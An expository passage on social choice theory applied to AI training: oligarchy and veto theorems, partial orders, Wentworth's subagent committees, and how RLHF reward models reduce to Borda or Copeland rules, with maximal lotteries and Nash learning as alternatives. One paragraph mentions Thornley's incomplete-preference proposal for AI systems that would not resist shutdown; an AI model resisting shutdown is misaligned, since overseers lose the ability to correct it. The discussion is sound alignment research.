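When members of the oligarchy disagree about a pair of alternatives, the two are tied. Gibbard calls this a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the rule that let any single member of the old Polish parliament block a decision.

If the oligarchy includes everyone, the result is the *Pareto extension rule*, which declares a tie unless everyone agrees. Its ties are not transitive. For the three voters, x ties with both z and w, but z ranks above w. Arrow's full requirements rule out every oligarchy with two or more members, which leaves only a dictator.

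### When only cycles are forbidden

A group could require only that its strict preferences never form a cycle. In 1972 the economists Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein found that somebody may still have a veto over every pair of options. *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) lists the theorem's assumptions as unanimity, independence and *positive responsiveness*. Positive responsiveness means that a tie breaks as soon as one person moves towards either option.

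Positive responsiveness is a strong requirement. Suppose 19 people rank one option above another only when at least 18 of them agree, and otherwise declare a tie. With up to 18 options, this supermajority rule cannot produce a cycle, and no single person can block a decision. But a 12 to 7 split is still a tie when it becomes 13 to 6, so the rule violates positive responsiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that symmetrical supermajority rules in general do so.

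Even without this condition, a veto reappears if there are enough options. *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2023) describes a theorem that Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977. It concerns methods that compare every pair of options, treat all pairs alike, and never lower an option's standing because it gains support. If there are at least as many options as people, any such method either produces a cycle for some profile or gives somebody a veto.

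If none of the 19 people has a veto, the group must sometimes overrule any given one of them. Since the method treats all pairs of options alike and extra support never hurts an option, any 18 people who agree on a pair must then prevail over the remaining person. If the 19 people hold the 19 rotations of a ranking of 19 options, 18 of them prefer each option to the next one in the original ranking, and 18 prefer the last option to the first, so the group's preferences are cyclic.

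Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, show that when there are more options than people, somebody must still have a veto over a minimum number of pairs, even if the method does not treat all pairs alike. This minimum depends on how many options and people there are.

Most elections have far more voters than candidates, so these theorems do not apply to them. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) studies when groups have a veto in such cases. With three options and 19 voters, requiring 13 votes prevents cycles and lets any seven people block a decision. This is much easier to defend than a veto held by a single person, but the rule still leaves many pairs tied.

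### When pairs may stay unranked

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, keeps full transitivity and instead lets the group leave pairs unranked, so the collective preference is a preorder. As in Arrow's theorem, the method must accept every profile and satisfy unanimity and independence. The method is again an oligarchy, but when the oligarchy's members disagree about a pair, the group leaves the pair unranked instead of tied.

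Weymark's proof is short. The unanimity condition ensures that the whole group gets its way when everyone agrees, so there must be a smallest set of people, G, that always gets its way when its members agree. Suppose some members of G prefer x to y and the others prefer y to x, yet the result places y at least as high as x. Since only the votes on x and y affect that pair, we can place a third option, w, wherever we like:

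| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G who prefer x to y | x, w, y |
| Members of G who prefer y to x | y, x, w |
| Everyone else | w, then x and y in their original order |

Everyone in G prefers x to w, so x ranks above w. Since y ranks at least as high as x, y also ranks above w by transitivity. But the only people who prefer y to w are the members of G who prefer y to x, so this smaller set has prevailed against everyone else.

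A set that prevails on one pair in this way prevails on every pair. Suppose its members rank y above w and w above v, and everyone else ranks w above both y and v. Then y is above w because the set prevails, and w is above v because everyone agrees. By transitivity, y is above v, however the others compare those two. Repeating this step extends the set's power to all pairs. But G was assumed to be the smallest set with that power, so the result cannot place y at least as high as x. By the same argument, it cannot place x at least as high as y, so the pair must be unranked.

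In Gibbard's setting, the same argument shows only that y is not strictly above x. Since his method must compare every pair, disagreement produces a tie.

If the method also treats all people equally, the oligarchy must include everyone. When individual rankings are strict, this leaves only the unanimity order. When individuals may rank options as tied, Weymark needs a stronger unanimity condition, under which x ranks above y if somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y. Letting people report how strongly they prefer one option to another does not help unless the group can compare the strength of different people's preferences.

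### The price of unanimity

A small oligarchy ranks more pairs but leaves more people without power. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance that k people agree on a given pair is 2 × (1/2)^k, because they can all agree in either direction:

| Members of the oligarchy | Share of pairs ranked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 19 | 0.0004% |

One hundred options form 4,950 pairs, and ten people with random rankings would all agree on only about ten of them. People with similar views agree more often, but this helps little in a large group. If 90% of a population prefer one option to another, ten people drawn at random are unanimous about 35% of the time, while 100 people are unanimous about once in 38,000 draws.

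A group can rank more pairs if it gives up transitivity but still avoids certain loops. A relation is *Suzumura consistent* if it has no loop of "at least as good as" judgements in which at least one is strict. The economist Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that these are exactly the relations that can be extended to a complete order, possibly with ties, without losing any strict preference.

Bossert and colleagues report that if there are at least as many options as people, the unanimity rule is still the only one that treats all people and pairs alike and meets the stronger unanimity condition. With fewer options, other rules become possible. For example, requiring 13 votes out of 19 keeps B over C and C over A in the 19-voter example. Earlier, we also added B over A because of this chain, but independence forbids that because only eight people prefer B to A. Without B over A, the relation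 is not transitive, but it is consistent and can be extended to the ranking B, C, A.

### Voters who leave pairs unranked

Individuals may also be unable to compare some options. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, give the example of someone who can easily compare two apartments but not an apartment and a house. They let both the voters and the group leave pairs unranked, and distinguish three kinds of powerful voter:

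- A *strong dictator*'s order is always the group's order.
- A *dictator*'s strict preferences always appear in the group's order.
- A *weak dictator* is never contradicted: if this voter prefers a to b, the group either ranks a above b or leaves the pair unranked.

The unanimity rule has no dictators, but every voter is a weak dictator. An undecided voter prevents unanimity just as an opponent does.

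A rule that ignores undecided voters and ranks a above b if somebody prefers a and nobody prefers b can produce a cycle even when no two people disagree. Suppose one person prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a, and none of them has any other preferences. Nobody opposes any of these comparisons, so the rule ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a.

Pini and colleagues consider methods that always produce an order in which either all the options that nothing beats tie with each other, or all the options that beat nothing do. They prove that, with at least two voters and three options, any such method that meets unanimity and independence must have a weak dictator. The condition on the order is a substantial restriction, and the unanimity order for the 19 voters fails it because all three options are unranked rather than tied.

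The impossibility remains when a method chooses a set of winners instead of an order. Pini and colleagues consider methods that meet two conditions. If every voter puts the same option alone at the top, that option is the only winner. A winner also stays a winner as long as no voter lowers it relative to another option. Under any such method, there is a voter who always has at least one top option among the winners.

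Majority voting can avoid weak dictators if voters' orders are suitably restricted. Pini and colleagues rank a above b if the people who prefer a to b outnumber those who prefer b to a or leave the pair unranked. This rule works if every way of completing the voters' orders gives a profile that satisfies value restriction. It also works if each voter names one favourite and leaves the other options unranked. An option named by more than half the voters then ranks above the others, and if no option is, the group ranks nothing.

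### Choosing from a partial order

A group can choose from a partial order by taking any option that no other option is ranked above. Weymark notes that a finite set always has at least one such unbeaten option. If some option is at least as good as all the others, the unbeaten options are exactly those that are at least as good as all the others. When no individual ranks two options as tied, the same options are unbeaten whether the group treats disagreements as ties or leaves those pairs unranked.

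For the three voters, the unanimity order allows x, y or z and excludes only w. But if y and z are unavailable, w becomes acceptable alongside x, because the voters don't unanimously prefer either one to the other. Heitzig's *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* defends this kind of change against a condition discussed by Sen, which requires that if two options are both acceptable in a small set, then either both or neither are acceptable in any larger set. Heitzig objects that two options may both be acceptable because the group cannot compare them, not because they are equally good.

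A series of acceptable choices can lead to a bad outcome. Suppose the three people have z and can swap it for x. The unanimity order does not rank x and z, so they may accept. It does not rank x and w either, so they may then swap x for w. They end up with w, although all three prefer z. Someone could then charge them to swap back to z and repeat the process.

### Committees with vetoes

The group can avoid this trap by refusing any swap that makes a member worse off. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth models a single agent with incomplete preferences as such a committee. His example is an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom. We can describe it as a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and each can veto a change.

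Nobody can exploit this committee through a cycle of swaps, because every swap it accepts leaves each member at least as well off. Wentworth also notes that such a committee can represent any partial order of finitely many options. According to Heitzig, it never needs more members than there are options. The unanimity order of the three voters, in which the only ranked pair is z above w, needs two members, with the rankings x, y, z, w and z, w, y, x.

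Wentworth's main application is financial markets. Traders accept only exchanges that do not make them worse off, and the distribution of wealth among them depends on past trades. He argued that a market can therefore be impossible to exploit even if it does not act as if it were maximising a single numerical measure of value, or *utility function*.

But a veto can make a committee miss an improvement. If the three people have w and can swap it for x and then x for z, two of them will veto the swap to x, so they keep w even though all three prefer z to w.

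Wentworth later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) he and David Lorell argue that committee members have a reason to trade away their vetoes. Their example includes these scores for pizza toppings:

| Topping | John's score | David's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

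Suppose half the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, neither swap happens, so they get mushroom and anchovy equally often, and John's score averages 1.5 and David's 2. If both give up their vetoes, they get anchovy and pepperoni equally often, and John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5. They now act as if they both ranked pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

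If the chance to get pepperoni comes up twice as often as the chance to get anchovy, David gains nothing by giving up his veto completely. But they can agree to cancel his veto at random half the time. They then get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom, so both still gain.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is possible whenever one option is ranked above another and a third is unranked against both. If no three options are related this way, unranked options behave like ties and a utility function can represent the preferences. They conclude that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. This conclusion matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that would not resist being shut down.

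Wentworth and Lorell's argument is informal. It assumes that the members expect the same offers, since otherwise they may not agree on the probabilities, and that they can negotiate and enforce a contract, which may be difficult or impossible. The original model is also inconsistent about foresight, because members ignore future offers when they vote on swaps but consider them when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or natural selection might supply the foresight.

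An agent that plans ahead may not need a contract. It can trade w for x if it knows it can then get z. It can also trade z for x if it remembers having had z and later refuses w. This policy avoids both traps without ranking x against z or w in advance. One objection is that, as the agent gives up more options, its memory restricts its choices much as additional preferences would. But these restrictions depend on the agent's past, so they do not show that it had a complete ranking from the start.

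The contract violates independence, so it does not contradict Weymark's theorem. John accepts anchovy over mushroom only because David accepts pepperoni over anchovy in return. The members gain by trading votes across pairs, which is impossible when each pair is decided separately.

### Choosing without a fixed order

*Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (Gibbard 2014) separates two ideas behind Arrow's theorem. *Independence* means a group's choice does not depend on people's preferences about unavailable options. *Fixity* means the choice follows a collective preference relation that stays the same whatever options are available. A group could therefore ignore unavailable options without deciding every pair in isolation.

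Heitzig treats a majority preference for y over x as an argument against choosing x. The group can still choose x if a chain of equally strong arguments leads from x back to y. In that case the argument gives no good reason to switch to y, because the same kind of reasoning leads back to x. Heitzig applies this test at every level of majority support and to arguments that are themselves chains. He proves that at least one option always passes at all levels, and a computer can find these options quickly.

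For the 19 voters, the test works like this:

| Support required | Majority preferences that count | Options that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 11 | B over C, C over A, A over B | A, B and C |
| 12 or 13 | B over C, C over A | B |
| 14 | C over A | B and C |
| 15 or more | none | A, B and C |

Only B passes at every level. For the three voters, every option except w passes. When everyone has a strict ranking, Heitzig's test always selects the same winners as Schulze's method.

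This approach needs only the number of people who make each judgement, so it also accepts individual preferences that are incomplete or cyclic, unlike a method that starts from strict rankings. Heitzig distinguishes people who consider two options equal from people who are undecided. An undecided person may want to leave the decision to others, while someone who considers the options equal may want the group to accept both or neither.

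Suppose five people prefer x to y, two prefer y to x, and the other 12 are undecided. One of Heitzig's definitions leaves out undecided people, so x has a majority of five out of seven. If the 12 instead consider the options equal, x has the support of only five out of 19, and there is no majority argument against y. The unanimity rule would leave x and y unranked in both cases, because two people prefer y to x.

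The drawback of Heitzig's approach is that the choice between two options can change when a third becomes available. The 19 people choose A if only A and B are available, but B if C is available too. Someone who controls which options are available can therefore still influence the outcome, even if the group considers all the available options at once.

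## What a reward model does with cyclic preferences

Developers who train an AI system on people's comparisons usually turn those comparisons into one number per response. The numbers rank every pair of responses, except where two numbers are equal. When majority preferences form a cycle, the numbers cannot match all of them, and how developers count the votes determines which ones they fail to match.

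### From comparisons to rewards

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. An AI model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people say which of two responses they prefer.
2. Developers fit a *reward model* to these judgements. This second model gives each response a number, its reward.
3. Developers adjust the AI model so that it writes high-reward responses more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

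The second step usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) and r(y) are the rewards of two responses, then

share of people who prefer x to y = 1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

The model predicts an even split if the rewards are equal. It predicts that 73% prefer x if x's reward is 1 higher, and 88% if it is 2 higher. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed judgements most probable.

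No set of rewards can express a cycle. Matching all three majorities in the 19-voter example would require B to have a higher reward than C, C than A, and A than B, so B's reward would have to be higher than itself. This problem does not depend on the Bradley-Terry formula. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* notes that it also affects systems that score several qualities separately and then add up the scores, because the sum is still a single number. A model that looks at two responses together and predicts which one people prefer can express a cycle, but the number of predictions needed to compare every pair among K responses grows with K².

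### Why rewards follow the Borda count

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward model's best-fitting rewards rank responses by their Borda scores. This holds when the model can give each response any reward, is fitted to the exact share of people who prefer each response to each other one, and gives every pair equal weight.

To see why, let p(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y, and let s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so that the model predicts a share of s(r(x) − r(y)). Fitting minimises a loss, which is the sum of −p(x, y) ln s(r(x) − r(y)) over all ordered pairs. If we raise r(x) slightly, the loss changes at a rate equal to the predicted support for x minus its actual support, summed over all rivals. At the minimum this rate is zero, so for every response x:

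sum of s(r(x) − r(y)) over all rivals y = sum of p(x, y) over all rivals y

The right-hand side is x's Borda score divided by the number of people. Including a comparison of x with itself adds 1/2 to both sides. The left-hand side is then the same increasing function of r(x) for every response, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the balance condition to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later restated the Borda result for RLHF.

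In the 19-voter example, the Borda scores are 21 for B, 20 for C and 16 for A. If we set A's reward to 0, the best fit gives C about 0.28 and B about 0.35. Its predictions differ considerably from the votes:

| Comparison | Actual support | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 68% | 52% |
| C over A | 74% | 57% |
| B over A | 42% | 59% |

The model predicts that most people prefer B to A, although 11 of the 19 prefer A. Its predictions are almost exactly the shares we would get by subtracting the circulating part, 19/3, from each margin on the loop. The fit keeps only the part of the votes that can be represented by scores.

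The third step of RLHF can magnify small differences in reward. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where β measures how strongly the developers push towards high rewards, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the AI model originally wrote A, B and C equally often, the new probabilities would be:

| Strength β | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
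| 1 | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| 10 | 66% | 32% | 2% |
| 50 | 97% | 3% | almost 0% |

With strong training, the AI model almost always writes B, even though B's Borda score is only one point higher than C's.

A reward model can also contradict a majority preference when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same votes as Schwartz's five-voter example, with colours as the options: two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Red has the highest Borda score and so gets the highest reward, although blue is the Condorcet winner. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable. The method's defenders see this as a way to find compromises, while critics object that it rewards blandness.

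The result also depends on which responses people compare. Language models often write the same answer in several wordings, and each wording counts as a separate response. Suppose the 19 people also compare a second wording of A, which they consider equivalent to the first. C gains 14 points from the extra comparison and B gains only 8. C now leads B by 34 to 29 and gets the highest reward, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

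### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, according to Halpern and colleagues. This changes the voting rule. Every p(x, y) is now 1 or 0, so the right-hand side of the balance condition is the number of rivals that x beats. The rewards therefore rank responses by their number of pairwise wins, which is Copeland's rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose this change for data in which several people judge each pair. It gives different results in all three examples:

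| Example | Ranking from vote shares | Ranking from majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 19 voters | B, C, A | all three tied |
| Three voters | z, y, x, w | y and z tied, above x and w tied |
| Five voters, colours | red, blue, green | blue, red, green |

A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so under Copeland's rule it always gets the highest reward. But if a response wins all its comparisons, raising its reward always improves the fit, so no finite reward is best. A small penalty on the squares of the rewards keeps them finite without changing their order.

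Majority labels do not remove the conflict within a cycle. In the three-voter example, y gets a higher reward than x, although two of the three people prefer x to y. The labels also discard the size of each majority, so a 10 to 9 result counts as much as a unanimous one. In the 19-voter example, the model gets no information that the majority for A over B is the weakest of the three.

### When some reward model could match every majority

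In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, when no pair ties, rewards can match the majority on every pair if and only if there is no cycle. Matching requires only that if a majority prefers x to y, then x has the higher reward. Without a cycle, the majority relation is a ranking, and any rewards that decrease down the ranking match the majority.

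The theorem does not guarantee that developers will find these rewards. In the colour example, rewards of 2 for blue, 1 for red and 0 for green match every majority preference, but a Bradley-Terry fit to the vote shares ranks red first.

Liu and colleagues also study how likely a cycle is. They assume that at least three annotators each have a strict ranking of all n responses, drawn independently from the same random model. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general version, called the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks the first response with probability proportional to the weights, picks the second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. No weight may be more than a fixed multiple of another, however many responses there are. In both versions, the chance of at least one cycle is at least

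1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In the Luce model, these constants depend on the number of annotators and the range of weights.

The proof divides the n responses into separate groups of three. With three annotators and equally likely rankings, each group forms a cycle with probability 1/18. The rankings within one group are independent of those in the others, so the chance that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3) when n is a multiple of three. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 16% with nine responses, 44% with 30 and 99.7% with 300. The true chances are higher because the proof doesn't count cycles among responses from different groups.

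In the theorem, the chance of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, instead report this limit for the number of annotators. With three responses and equally likely rankings, the chance of a cycle is only 8.8% even with a very large number of annotators. In the Luce model, if the weights all differ and the number of responses is fixed, the chance tends to zero as annotators are added, because the majorities come to follow the weights.

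This points to a limitation of the impossibility result. In the Luce model, the share of the whole population that prefers x to y is x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each reward equal to the logarithm of the weight. A reward model can therefore represent the population's preferences exactly, and the cycles appear only because the annotators are a small random sample of the population. If the aim is to follow the wider population's preferences, these cycles are sampling noise. They matter more if the annotators are the group whose preferences count, as in a committee.

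The guarantee for the Luce model can also be very weak in practice. With three annotators and weights that differ by up to a factor of ten, the proof guarantees at least a 50% chance of a cycle only once there are about 450 million responses. The true chance is much higher than this bound, which weakens further as annotators are added.

The other assumptions are also questionable. Real annotators usually see only a few responses and may be inconsistent, and groups of people may share values that the model leaves out. In the election surveys, shared values made cycles far rarer than they would be with random rankings. But an AI model can write an almost unlimited number of responses to a prompt, so a large n is more realistic here than in an election.

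Even when a cycle prevents a reward model from matching every majority preference, the model may mismatch only a few. In the earlier example of 100 options, where the last option beat the first, suitable rewards would match every majority except that one.

### One label for each pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, by the same five researchers, presents a more favourable result. Xiao and colleagues argue that paying several people to judge each pair is expensive, so most pairs have at most one label. They prove that when every pair has exactly one label, the reward model gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner, if there is one. If the labels form a complete ranking, the reward model recovers it. With one label per pair, the vote shares are all 1 or 0, so the standard method already follows Copeland's rule. They suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice.

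The theorem requires exactly one label for every pair, which is stricter than "at most one". If some pairs have no label, responses may have different numbers of comparisons, and the reward model no longer simply counts wins.

A larger problem is that the winner according to the labels may not be the winner according to the group. Suppose that for each pair of colours, we ask one of the five people at random, choosing afresh each time. Everyone prefers red to green, so only the other two labels can vary:

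| Labels | Chance | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red beats blue | 40% | red |
| Blue beats red and green | 36% | blue |
| Blue beats red, green beats blue | 24% | all three tied |

Blue is the group's Condorcet winner, but red is more likely to get the highest reward. Collecting a single label per pair therefore does not ensure that the reward model follows the majority.

If one person judges all three pairs consistently, there is no cycle, and the reward model reproduces that person's ranking. Blue then comes first 60% of the time. For an early RLHF system, OpenAI similarly asked each annotator to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. But a reward model learns from many prompts. If it treats similar prompts alike, it combines the judgements of different annotators, and its rewards move back towards the Borda count.

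### Reward models that cannot tell responses apart

The equivalences with Borda and Copeland assume each response can have any reward. Real reward models first convert a response into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and then calculate the reward from it, so two responses with the same embedding must have the same reward.

Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single set of rewards can explain, such as cycles. They show that a more detailed embedding reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by revealing more cycles.

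In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next by a two-thirds majority. If the embedding cannot distinguish the first response from the third, both get the same reward, and the model predicts an even split between them. If the embedding can distinguish all three, the model has the information it needs but still cannot represent the cycle.

Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated preferences and on three real datasets about jokes, sushi and AI responses. As the embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total error was often lowest when the embeddings were moderately detailed. They derive a similar result for direct preference optimisation, which trains the AI model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

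Even when preferences are cyclic, a more detailed embedding cannot raise the lowest possible total error if it keeps every distinction the simpler one makes, as the theory assumes, because it can reproduce the same rewards. In the example with three responses, the best rewards are all equal with either embedding, so the total error is the same and only its division into two parts changes. If the measured total rises, the cause must be something other than the cycles, such as an imperfect fit or an embedding that does not keep the earlier distinctions. However, a better embedding cannot remove the error that comes from cycles.

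### Reversing a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models limited to weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding. These models cannot always match the Borda ranking, and the best-fitting one may even reverse a unanimous preference.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen with a single judge. In the following version of their example, the judge's score for a response is half its first feature plus its second. We fit a reward that is also a weighted sum of the two features, but limit the size of its weights:

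| Response | Features | Judge's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The judge prefers c to b, but the reward model ranks b above c. The features of a are far from those of b and c, so increasing the weight on the first feature greatly improves the fit for the two comparisons with a. The small difference between b and c has little influence. When several judges disagree, the rewards need no explicit limit, because large rewards worsen the fit for whichever judge they contradict.

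Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to AI systems trained on written principles, treating each principle as a voter. A response could then get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic. They prove that more flexible reward models do not always solve the problem. A unanimous preference can still be reversed if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a simple neural network of any fixed width with suitable limits on its parameters. Their counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible, with d(d + 1) + 2 responses for polynomials of degree d, or 112 for degree 10. A model that is flexible enough for a given set of responses can follow their Borda scores, which always respect unanimous preferences.

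Changing the data can help more than changing the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that when at least two voters have different priorities, weighted-sum rewards respect every unanimous preference if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the sizes vary. Developers can rescale the differences to the same size, but covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons.

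These conditions still do not guarantee that rewards follow majorities. Dong and colleagues credit the paper with a method that also secures majority consistency, but the paper's latest version proves that the reward model may fail to match the majorities even when some weighted sum would match all of them. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether matching them is desirable. If just over half the voters share one set of priorities and the rest share another, following every majority means adopting the first set completely. If a few voters then switched, the second set would replace it, whereas a developer might prefer a compromise that changes gradually.

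## Training and evaluating AI systems without forcing a single ranking

A reward model has to rank A, B and C, even though the 19 voters' majority preferences form a cycle. Developers can avoid forcing a ranking by choosing among the options at random, using a model that can represent a cycle, or training only on the pairs that a partial order ranks.

### Choosing by lottery

Imagine a game in which two players each secretly name an option. The player whose option wins the majority vote receives the margin in points, and the other player loses as many. For the 19 voters, the first player's points are:

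| First player names | Opponent names A | Opponent names B | Opponent names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | −9 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 9 | −7 | 0 |

As in rock-paper-scissors, someone who always chooses the same option will lose to an opponent who notices, so it is safer to choose at random. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities for choosing each option that no opponent can beat on average. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn.

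In a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B gets 9/19, A gets 7/19 and C gets 3/19. Against an opponent who names A, the lottery loses 3 points with probability 9/19 and gains 9 points with probability 3/19, for an expected result of zero. The expected results against B and C are also zero.

A has the lowest Borda score, but the lottery picks it more than twice as often as C because A beats B, the most likely choice.

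A Condorcet winner always gets probability 1, so if we add D in second place on every ballot, the lottery always picks D. For the three voters, it picks x, y and z each a third of the time. It never picks w, because naming z is never worse than naming w and is sometimes better. The lottery therefore preserves the unanimous preference for z over w, which merging the cycle into a tie discarded.

Adding an exact copy of an option to the lottery does not change the other options' probabilities. If the 19 people also compare a second wording of A that they consider equivalent, the two wordings share A's probability of 7/19. With a reward model, adding the second wording moved the highest reward from B to C. But Halpern and colleagues warn that a very close but inexact copy can change the lottery.

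For example, suppose A beats B by 10 votes to 9, so the lottery always picks A. We then add a second wording of A, and 18 of the 19 people rank the two wordings next to each other. The other person ranks B between them, so the second wording loses to B by 10 to 9. If the second wording also beats the first by 10 to 9, the three responses form a cycle with equal margins. B's probability rises from zero to one third because one person ranked B between two slightly different wordings of A.

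*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that gaining support can also reduce an option's probability. Suppose two people join the 19, one ranking A, B, C and the other C, B, A. Their votes cancel, so the lottery stays the same. If the second person then moves A above B, A's margin over B rises from 3 to 5. The probabilities become 7/21 for A, 9/21 for B and 5/21 for C, so A's chance falls from 37% to 33%.

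### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, trains a language model towards a maximal lottery. Developers first train a preference model to estimate what share of people prefer the first of two responses. They then train the language model to write responses that people would prefer to those of an opponent, usually a version of the same model. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its probabilities of giving each response.

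One common procedure repeatedly raises the probability of responses that do well against the model's current responses. Suppose the model starts by writing A, B and C equally often. If comparing a response with itself counts as half a win, B wins 53.5% of its comparisons, C wins 51.8% and A wins 44.7%. The first step therefore favours the responses in their Borda order, as RLHF does. But as B becomes more common, A's win rate rises because A beats B. RLHF keeps the rewards fixed, so it continues to move the model towards B.

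With suitable step sizes, the average of the probabilities over many rounds approaches the maximal lottery, though the probabilities themselves may keep circling. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves this for a version in which the preference model also changes between rounds. The average's largest possible disadvantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the goal of Nash learning is exactly the maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random. The result requires dropping the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. With the penalty, the equilibrium is unique but closer to the original model's behaviour.

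The paper also tests the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, which has to name red, blue or green as its favourite colour. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from each simulated population and trained one copy with RLHF and another with a self-play method:

| Simulated population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | almost always red | almost always blue |
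| The same people choosing only between red and blue | almost always blue | almost always blue |
| One person for each ranking in a wheel | always one colour (green in this run) | each colour about a third of the time |

In the cyclic case, RLHF turned an accidental difference in reward into a fixed answer. Self-play avoided this, but the test was easy, because any method that treated the three colours alike would also choose each one a third of the time. A cycle with unequal margins, like the one with 19 voters, would show whether training finds the right probabilities. Real prompts also have far more than three possible responses.

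*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, without the penalty, Nash learning gives positive probability to more than one response exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A response that 51% of people prefer to every alternative therefore gets a probability of 1, even if the other 49% prefer a different response. When there is no Condorcet winner and no pair ties, at least three responses get positive probability.

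Sauermann showed how quickly Condorcet winners become rare. The paper extends this result to the Luce model, up to logarithmic factors, and presents it as good news for diversity. But annotators who share standards would often have a Condorcet winner, and the AI model would then give a single answer.

Halpern and colleagues describe another argument for the lottery, based on how much people value the responses. Suppose each vote is a noisy sign of these values. A method that uses only the votes cannot always find the response with the highest average value. In the worst case, the best achievable average value is about η/2 times the lottery's, where η is a large number that measures how reliably people vote for what they value more. No method that uses only the votes can guarantee a noticeably better ratio.

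### Different answers by chance

One objection is that two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. Language models already choose their words partly at random, but here chance would also decide which position the model takes on a disputed point. That is much harder to defend when people want advice about a medicine or a legal right than when they want ideas for a story, where it may be welcome.

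The lottery also doesn't remove the majorities' objections, since in a cycle most people prefer another response to whichever one a user gets. It guarantees only that no other response or lottery would do better on average.

One might defend a lottery as a way of giving each group its turn, but a maximal lottery doesn't divide the probabilities this way. C gets 16%, although 32% of the people rank it first. Kim and colleagues propose *population-proportional alignment*, which aims to give each response a probability close to the share of people who rank it first:

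| Option | People who rank it first | Maximal lottery | Proportional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 42% | 47% | 42% |
| C | 32% | 16% | 32% |
| A | 26% | 37% | 26% |

Pairwise votes set an upper limit on how many people rank each option first, although they do not identify those people. Anyone who ranks B first votes for B in every comparison, so their number cannot exceed B's lowest vote count, which is 8 of the 19 people. The limits for C and A are 6 and 5. The method makes each option's probability proportional to its limit. Here the limits add up to 19, so each probability equals the share of people who rank that option first.

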